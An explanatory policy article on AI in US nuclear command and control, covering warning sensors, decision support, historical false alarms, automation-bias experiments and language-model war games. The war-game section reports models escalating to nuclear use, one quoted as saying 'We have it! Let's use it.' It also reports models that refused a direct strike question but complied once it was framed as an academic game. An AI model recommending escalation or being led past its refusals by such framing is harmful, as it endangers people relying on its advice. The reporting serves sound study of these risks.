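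In August 2024, Cotton described a tool for analyzing large amounts of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data. This could include photographs of a submarine base or intercepted radio traffic, which an analyst usually has longer to study than a warning crew has to study a launch. In October, he said STRATCOM had set up a division to bring new technologies into its intelligence work. These statements show official interest in using AI for intelligence, but they don't show that STRATCOM plans to use it to identify missile launches.

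Alex Wellerstein, a specialist in nuclear secrecy at the Stevens Institute of Technology, suggested that Cotton might mean an algorithm that searches satellite data for launches and predicts where the missiles will land. He did not find this especially frightening, and told 404 Media that Cotton's sentences become rather ordinary if one replaces "AI" with "computer analysis" (404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI*).

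The new satellites make the inference more plausible. Many satellites in low orbits will produce more data than a few in high ones, and the crews will have no more time to look at it. The Space Force will need software to condense it into something a person can read, and machine learning is an obvious candidate.

The next task is to combine the sensor data. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines data from satellites, radars and detectors of nuclear explosions into a single assessment. The Pentagon upgrades it periodically but has not announced that an upgrade will include AI. The non-traditional sensors that Admiral Correll wants to add would give the system more data to reconcile.

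The military relies on two kinds of sensor, infrared and radar, because a fault in one should not affect the other. If a single machine-learning program combined and interpreted the data from both, an error in its training could make both readings look like the same attack, and an officer would see two confirmations that came from one mistake. Engineers could avoid this by using a separately developed program for each sensor and leaving the comparison to people or simple rules.

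Both tasks fall under the "informing" half of the pledge. Under any sensible reading, deciding whether a signal is a missile counts as critical to informing the president. It is less clear whether sorting intelligence photographs months before a crisis does.

### Options and plans

STRATCOM's decision support tools are the clearest case of AI in development for nuclear command. But "decision support" could mean anything from a map that updates itself to a program that ranks strike options. Cotton's phrase "human-led" implies that a person asks the questions and judges the answers, but it leaves unclear whether the program would recommend one option over another.

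Wellerstein took Cotton to mean systems that analyze and pass on information. If he is right, the tools might show which forces are ready or how long a bomber would need to reach its target. A more ambitious tool could draft a new plan when none on the president's menu fits. In section 1638, Congress mentioned more efficient planning among the benefits of AI, so the idea has some political support. Such a tool would also suit the limited strikes that Elbridge Colby wants the Pentagon to prepare, since planners may have to work out an option for a small regional strike during the war.

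No official has said publicly that AI drafts or ranks nuclear options today. Cotton's rule against letting AI make decisions does not forbid this, because the president would still choose among the options. Drafting or ranking options also counts as informing the decision, but it comes closer to the decision itself than any other use officials have described.

A more modest change, connecting databases automatically, may come first. Cotton wanted this to replace "hand-jamming", military slang for typing information into a system manually. It should prevent many copying errors, but it would also remove a person who sometimes notices that a number makes no sense. A data-entry clerk can be the only person who looks at a particular figure before it reaches a briefing, though few people would think of the clerk as a human in the loop.

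### Carrying the order

Officials have said far less about AI in the communications that carry an order to the forces. In its fiscal 2027 budget request for the E-130J, quoted by Trevithick, the Navy says the aircraft is supposed to use almost every radio band, from very low frequencies to satellite links, to maximize the chance that "an emergency message is received". The Navy's description lists encryption devices, modems, cooling and protection against electromagnetic pulse, but not AI.

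In principle, AI could still help by learning which surviving route was most likely to work after an attack, when many links would be down and others jammed. It could do this without reading or altering the message. Neither Kadlec's nor Gebara's testimony includes a public plan for this. Nobody has publicly ruled it out either, although under section 1638 AI should not compromise the checks crews make on an order.

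The rules for nuclear software would slow the adoption of AI. GAO found that more of Sentinel's source code than the program had expected will need nuclear certification, an extra approval for software in nuclear weapon systems. The team was struggling to get conventional code certified. A machine-learning model would be harder to certify because a reviewer cannot read it line by line to see how it will handle every message.

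Message routing falls mainly under the "executing" half of the pledge, but the same satellites carry the president's conference calls, so a routing fault could disrupt both informing the president and executing the president's orders at the same time.

### Cyber defense, maintenance and training

AI might have to act fastest in cyber defense. Cotton cited growing cyber threats as one reason for wanting AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Gebara told Congress that the Air Force was putting "advanced cybersecurity programs" into every part of its NC3 modernization, but he did not say whether they use AI. The law already requires an annual assessment of the system's resistance to cyberattack, and in 2021 Congress ordered an independent "Failsafe Review" of risks that could lead to unauthorized or accidental nuclear use.

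A program that only alerts an engineer to suspicious traffic is compatible with the pledge, but one that disconnects a suspicious computer by itself may not be, because the computer might be relaying a warning or an order. Waiting for a person could give an intruder time to spread, while acting at once could cut off a launch crew. This work is neither "informing" nor "executing", but a mistake could interrupt both. The sensible course is to let software isolate equipment that has a working backup and to require a person's approval before it disconnects the last remaining link.

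Maintenance is the least controversial use. Software could compare readings from thousands of components and spot a radio or generator that is likely to fail. The host of CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) recalled that Cotton had described AI as a way to make the nuclear enterprise more efficient. But predicting faults requires good maintenance records and live data, and the new programs are not far along in collecting them. GAO found that Sentinel had not finished its plan for a "digital twin", a computer model of a system that updates as the real one changes. The E-130J program had cut back its plans to link engineering data and intended to use what remained only for maintenance.

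Cotton said that everyone who uses these tools must be able to recognize unexpected behavior, and that people who can bring AI into combat are hard to find because industry pays more. He did not announce any plan to use AI to train crews, for example by generating new attack scenarios for exercises. The pledge does not clearly cover force management, which includes maintenance and training. But an exercise that taught officers to trust a faulty program would affect how they responded to a real attack.

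| Function | What officials have said | Public status of AI | Part of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing sensor data | It could analyze intelligence and surveillance data | Wanted; use in missile detection neither confirmed nor denied | Informing |
| Combining warnings | More types of sensor would help | No announced AI program | Informing |
| Options and plans | STRATCOM is developing decision support tools | In development since at least October 2024 | Informing |
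| The decision itself | AI must never make it | Ruled out | The decision |
| Routing messages | New satellites and aircraft will add links | No announced AI program | Mainly executing |
| Cyber defense | Threats make AI more necessary | Cyber programs funded; AI's role unstated | Could affect both |
| Maintenance and training | AI could improve efficiency | Early data work, no named AI program | Outside both, for the most part |

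### Links with conventional networks and Golden Dome

AI outside NC3 can still influence a nuclear decision. Cotton said that no military command would fight a future war alone and that data would have to move freely between the commands' systems. He also argued that AI would allow closer integration of conventional and nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service reports that Pentagon officials have discussed joining the conventional and nuclear command systems and have looked for commercial technology to use in NC3.

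Conventional and nuclear forces already share some equipment, including AEHF satellites. Sharing a satellite is fairly harmless in this respect, because two encrypted messages can pass through it without affecting each other. Sharing data is riskier, because a conclusion from one command's software may then appear in another command's briefing.

Suppose that, during a war in Asia, a regional headquarters uses a machine-learning program to search satellite images for mobile missile launchers. The program's output indicates that several have left their garrisons, and an analyst includes this in a summary. Hours later, NORAD receives an ambiguous launch signal, and an officer looking for corroborating intelligence finds the summary, which seems to provide it. By then nobody in the conference may know that the finding came from software, or how often that software is wrong. This is the kind of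 influence from outside the nuclear system that Shanahan warned about, and very probably what Cotton meant by "indirect integration".

Golden Dome, the planned missile-defense system for which the Pentagon wants AI, could give AI a shorter route into the nuclear command system. The Congressional Research Service says some of the radars and other systems used for missile warning also serve missile defense. The new tracking satellites would presumably serve both too, since intercepting a missile requires tracking it.

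Different errors are acceptable in missile defense and nuclear warning. A defense battery that fires at a decoy wastes only an interceptor, so its designers may want software that treats doubtful objects as warheads. In nuclear warning, the same setting would exaggerate the size of an attack. If Golden Dome sent NORAD its tracks with objects labeled as warheads or decoys, officers would need to know which setting had produced the labels. Such a connection is possible, but the Pentagon has not publicly described one.

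Sharing data could equally prevent a mistake, because more sensors following the same object might show within a minute or two that it was a satellite launch or a false reading. The danger is in treating results as independent when they come from the same software.

The pledge is broad enough to cover these cases, because it applies to informing the president and does not mention NC3. Applying it is harder because STRATCOM can set requirements for its own network, while another command or a missile-defense office may have bought the relevant program. The October 2024 framework would probably have required extra testing of such software, but it is no longer in force.

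### Would AI give the president more time?

Cotton argued that AI could give leaders more time to decide, or "decision space". He also worried that without common data, leaders might receive contradictory reports or miss something important. Both concerns are reasonable, because an officer comparing several screens by eye will sometimes overlook a conflict that a program would catch.

Saving time in a missile attack is difficult because human slowness causes only some of the delay. Radar may not see a missile until about 10 minutes after launch because the curve of the earth blocks its view, and software can't change that. Suppose a program cuts the analysis of satellite data from three minutes to 30 seconds. If the president waits for radar, he gets confirmation no sooner than before. He gains two and a half minutes only if he acts on the satellite data alone, without the radar check meant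 to protect him from a false alarm.

Software could save time elsewhere. It might shorten the assessment once the radar data arrived, and it might help the Pentagon's command center write the launch message, which now takes a minute or two. The gain would be modest, but even one extra minute would be valuable to a president who has six minutes to decide. Someone would have to make sure the president gets that minute, because advisers could fill it with more options or planners could move the whole schedule forward.

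Cotton spoke of "faster and better decisions". A system designed to speed up decisions could leave the president less time to make them. Quicker work by everyone else, followed by a pause that his staff did not treat as a delay, would help the president most.

The case for using AI is stronger in slower crises. In a regional war lasting days, the problem would be the number of reports and their uneven quality, and people would have time to check a program's findings. The case is also stronger for maintenance. Software that correctly predicts a radio failure lets a technician fix the radio before a president needs it, and a false alarm wastes an afternoon of the technician's time.

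Machine learning may also make errors harder to understand. Wellerstein pointed out that after past false alarms, people worked out the cause, such as a broken chip or light reflecting off clouds, and used that knowledge to interpret later warnings. With machine learning, they may see that a program made a mistake without finding out why. He thought that rigorous testing and well-informed operators could reduce the problem. Whether officers would challenge a program's high-confidence output during an attack depends on automation bias and on how they train.

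### What is classified

The Pentagon has not published the design of its warning software, the functions of STRATCOM's decision tools, the tests they must pass, or how much it spends on AI for NC3. Kadlec's and Gebara's silence on AI in April 2026 is therefore poor evidence that there is none, especially since both men were defending large purchases and had only a few paragraphs for NC3. Any rules for these systems in the classified annex to Trump's June 2026 memorandum would also be secret.

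Vague language adds to the secrecy. 404 Media complained that "AI" describes many different technologies and that officials rarely specify which they mean. The term could cover both a rule-based program that filters satellite data and a language model that drafts a president's briefing.

The Pentagon could disclose whether any machine-learning program helps judge if an attack is real, and whether a person reviews the result before it goes to the president. It could do so without revealing how the program works or helping an enemy. Senator Gillibrand's bill could at least require the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees about such systems.

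## What a human in the loop can and cannot prevent

The pledge puts a person between a machine's mistake and a nuclear launch, which helps only if the person notices the mistake. In three well-known false alarms, people noticed, mostly because they could compare the machine's output with something that did not have the same fault.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces showed a large Soviet attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Meanwhile, officers checked directly with the sensor sites and learned that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected any missiles. After about six minutes, they concluded that there was no attack.

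On June 3, 1980, screens in Nebraska and at the Pentagon again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and the two command centers' displays did not match. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's sensors had detected nothing. A failed chip in a communications device had been putting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained zeros.

The third alarm came from a new Soviet satellite system, which reported one American missile launch and then four more on September 26, 1983. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, could not wait for radar to confirm the launches, and he told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellites. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

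In the two American cases, the sensors were working and the fault was in the equipment that processed or passed on their data, so anyone who checked the sensors directly could find it. Petrov had no such check and relied on his idea of what a real attack would look like. A program trained only to recognize launches would not have had that idea.

Everyone who caught these errors was on the "informing" side of the process. Petrov could not launch anything himself, so a promise that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, like the Lima statement, would have allowed a government to replace him with software.

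Three successes do not show how often people would catch such an error, since a failure could have ended in nuclear war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly argues that the Cold War passed without a nuclear war because people managed a continuous risk, sometimes barely. The paper also predicts that AI-generated disinformation will make crises harder to calm, though better early warning could offset some of that.

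### When two alarms come from one mistake

The military asks for two kinds of sensor so that one fault cannot produce both warnings. A simple calculation, using made-up figures because the real ones are secret, shows how much this safeguard matters.

Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million. A satellite channel and a radar channel each detect 99% of attacks, and each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 when there is no attack. Over a billion days there would be 1,000 attacks. The satellite channel would report 990 of them and would also give 999,999 false alarms. After a single alarm, the chance that the attack is real is:

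990 ÷ (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.1%

Now the radar channel gives an alarm too. If its errors are independent, it confirms about 980 of the 990 detected attacks but repeats only about 1,000 of the false alarms:

980 ÷ (980 + 1,000) ≈ 50%

Finally, suppose that the same AI model interprets both channels, and that a flaw in it makes the radar channel repeat half of the satellite channel's false alarms. That adds about 500,000 double false alarms to the roughly 500 that still happen by coincidence:

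980 ÷ (980 + 500,500) ≈ 0.2%

The officer sees two alarms in either case. The chance of an attack is about one in two if the channels are independent, but about one in 500 with the shared model, barely higher than after a single alarm. An officer who did not know about the shared model would overestimate the danger by a factor of about 250 and could pass that estimate to the president in good faith. People could vouch for the warning, make the decision and turn the keys, all as the pledge requires, and still respond to an attack that did not exist.

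| Two alarms, with | False alarms in each channel | Double false alarms in a billion days | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 day in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1% of false alarms repeated | 1 day in 1,000 | 11,000 | 8% |
| Half of false alarms repeated | 1 day in 1,000 | 500,500 | 0.2% |
| Better software, half repeated | 1 day in 10,000 | 50,000 | 2% |
| Better software, independent errors | 1 day in 10,000 | 10 | 99% |

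The last two rows show what could happen if AI software cut false alarms in each channel to a tenth. Two independent alarms would then be close to proof of an attack, but if the channels shared half of their remaining errors, two alarms would be much weaker evidence than they were with the older software. With the older software, if one channel repeats just 1% of the other's false alarms, the chance that two alarms indicate a real attack falls from 50% to 8%.

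The result also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. In a severe crisis, where the chance of an attack might be one in 1,000 per day, two independent alarms that both sounded would be wrong about once in 1,000 times. With the shared flaw, they would be wrong about one time in three. Real warnings also carry more information than a yes or no, such as the number of missiles, and such details helped Petrov.

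### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

An officer who knew about the shared model could discount the second alarm. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, makes this less likely. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which errors in the Patriot air-defense system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The units usually left the system on its automatic settings.

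Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

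Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The evidence is indirect, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, but it suggests that a short introductory course could make a warning crew more trusting of AI without making the crew better at spotting errors.

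A later experiment measured how often AI advice led people into error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who are training to be Army officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

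The cadets also paid more attention to testing, changing their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The difference is encouraging because it may come from training, although the experiment can't prove that. But the cadets were identifying drawings of aircraft for a small amount of course credit, so the experiment didn't test whether they would tell a general that his warning system was wrong while missiles might be in the air.

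Years of good performance could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Crews would learn to trust a nuclear warning system that was right every day for ten years, and they would get almost no practice at spotting its errors. The experiment also could not test the opposite failure, in which people miss something because the software gave no alert.

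People can also override a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Because the people in the loop made the mistake, this is the best historical case for the view that AI could reduce errors in human judgment.

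The experiments seem to support that view. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of aircraft correctly, little better than guessing, and the cadets 77%, so a reliable aid would help both groups. Both groups also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as the design would produce in total for the easier rounds with AI advice, so they appear to include many in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

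For nuclear warning, though, the two kinds of error have very different consequences. A president who wrongly dismisses a real warning may lose the land-based missiles and other forces, but the submarines at sea can still retaliate. A president who believes a false one may start a nuclear war. There is therefore a stronger case for AI that helps officers rule out an attack, by recognizing a satellite launch or a faulty sensor, than for AI that helps them confirm one. It would need checking too, because an enemy might try to disguise a real attack as one of those harmless events.

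### Language models in war games

A president hears advice on what to do as well as warnings, and researchers have tested how large language models behave when they have to choose a course of action.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models run eight imaginary countries. In each 14-turn simulation, a single model played every country, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each model played each of three scenarios ten times. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once explained an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

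All five models tended to build up their forces, and some escalated suddenly in ways the researchers could not predict. These models are now several generations old, so their escalation rates are mainly of historical interest.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported much more nuclear use from newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders chose their actions simultaneously. Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. Claude reached that level in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

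Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and 100% of those with one. A test without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

The 95% figure may partly reflect the game's rules, which rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne also counted any move above a certain point on his scale as tactical use, but some of those moves, such as a "strategic nuclear threat", were threats, so the 95% may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

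All-out nuclear war happened three times in the study. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the top of the scale. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* (2026) used that count for a deliberately absurd headline, to show how easily the study could produce misleading ones.

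War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) objects more broadly that treating games between language models as wargaming is a "category error", because wargames exist to study how people think. On this view, Payne's games provide evidence about the models but little about a nuclear crisis that people control. That is a fair criticism of using the games as forecasts, but there is still reason to study the models if people in such a crisis would be taking their advice. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody was giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models were already advising human strategists.

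*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to testing that role. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists. Half of the scenarios were about escalation and offered five options, from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the countries and wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of the escalation answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22%, depending on the model.

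| Study | What the models did | How often they went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | Five models ran countries by themselves | 0 to 0.2% of actions with safety training, about 7% without |
| Payne, 2026 | Three models played rival leaders | 95% of games reached the tactical level |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | Eight models recommended one option | Use in under 2% of answers, threats in 8 to 22% |

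The three rates measure different things, so they do not show a trend. A game with dozens of moves gives a model many chances to cross a line that it would rarely cross in a single answer.

The models' answers were also unstable, which is more worrying for decision support. All five runs of the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If an aide asked such a model once and put its answer in a briefing, whether the briefing included a nuclear threat could depend on chance. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this may reflect real differences in strategy, and they had no human answers for comparison.

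*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen and colleagues, 2026) had nine models advise a country at the end of a crisis and varied only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave inside a planning tool.

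A decision-support tool should be safer than a simulated leader. The simulated leader's choice takes effect at once and the next turn builds on it, while a person using a tool can ask again, consult someone else or ignore the answer. The tool also has no territory to win. But it can shape the decision by leaving out an option, listing one first or describing it favorably. Rivera and colleagues warned that busy leaders might come to carry out a model's advice with little thought, in effect leaving the model in charge.

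A tool might also give wrong advice about how an enemy would react. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a wargame about Arctic defense, found that states played by AI could behave too rationally and fail to reflect the psychology of leaders and the politics around them. If a president threatened a nuclear strike because software wrongly predicted that a calm, calculating opponent would back down, the president would still have made the decision, but based on bad advice.

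### Going further than the pledge

One response is to restrict what AI may do in warning and planning, whoever makes the final decision. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argued in a July speech, published as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), that the speed AI makes possible could weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as decisions. A strict rule would bar any use of machine learning in judging whether an attack is under way.

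A strict rule would exclude software that might prevent a false alarm. It may also be late for a general ban. Kimball quoted STRATCOM's current commander as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", though the commander was talking about data analysis and did not mention missile warning. A narrower rule seems more practical. AI could draw attention to a possible launch or suggest an innocent explanation, but its output could not count as one of the two confirmations. That output might still influence officers who had seen it, so the rule would reduce the problem without removing it.

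Another proposal is to have different teams build the software for satellites and for radar, using different data, and to let crews keep access to the kind of sensor readings that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. This would cost more, and the two programs would sometimes disagree, which would take time to resolve. They could also still make the same mistakes, because there is no data from a real nuclear missile attack and both teams would probably train their programs on similar simulations. The Pentagon would have to measure how often the two programs failed together, and the table above suggests that even 1% is too often.

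Testing standards would help with this. For language models, Jensen and colleagues recommend that testers repeat every question, shuffle the order of the options, change the countries involved and report how often the answers agree. They also want tests of the complete system, with its instructions and documents, because it may behave differently from the model alone. Perry World House argues that the military effects of AI depend more on organizations than on any single model. By that reasoning, a test of warning software should include the crew that uses it.

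Tests can't establish the numbers that matter most. By a standard statistical rule, a channel would have to run for about 3,000 days, more than eight years, without a false alarm before engineers could be 95% confident that it gave one on fewer than one day in 1,000. A major software update would restart the count. Simulated data can speed this up, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to simulate. Advice on strategy often has no correct answer to test against. A certificate might also lead crews to trust the system and stop checking it.

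Giving the president more time would help against every kind of error, including human ones. In 1979, the officers needed about six minutes to establish that no attack was under way. Bruce Blair estimated that a president might have no longer than that to decide in some situations. The United States could give up the option of launching its land-based missiles before an attack arrives, or change the missiles so that crews need hours to launch them.

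Critics reply that an enemy might then hope to destroy those missiles in their silos, and that in a crisis both sides might race to ready their forces again, which could look like preparation for an attack. Submarines at sea would survive, which weakens the first objection, and the Pentagon said in 2022 that US forces could absorb a first strike. The second objection is a serious problem for missiles that need hours to prepare, but it does not apply to a decision simply to wait, which requires no change to the missiles and no agreement with Russia or China. However, a president could reverse that decision during an attack, and nobody outside the government could verify it beforehand.
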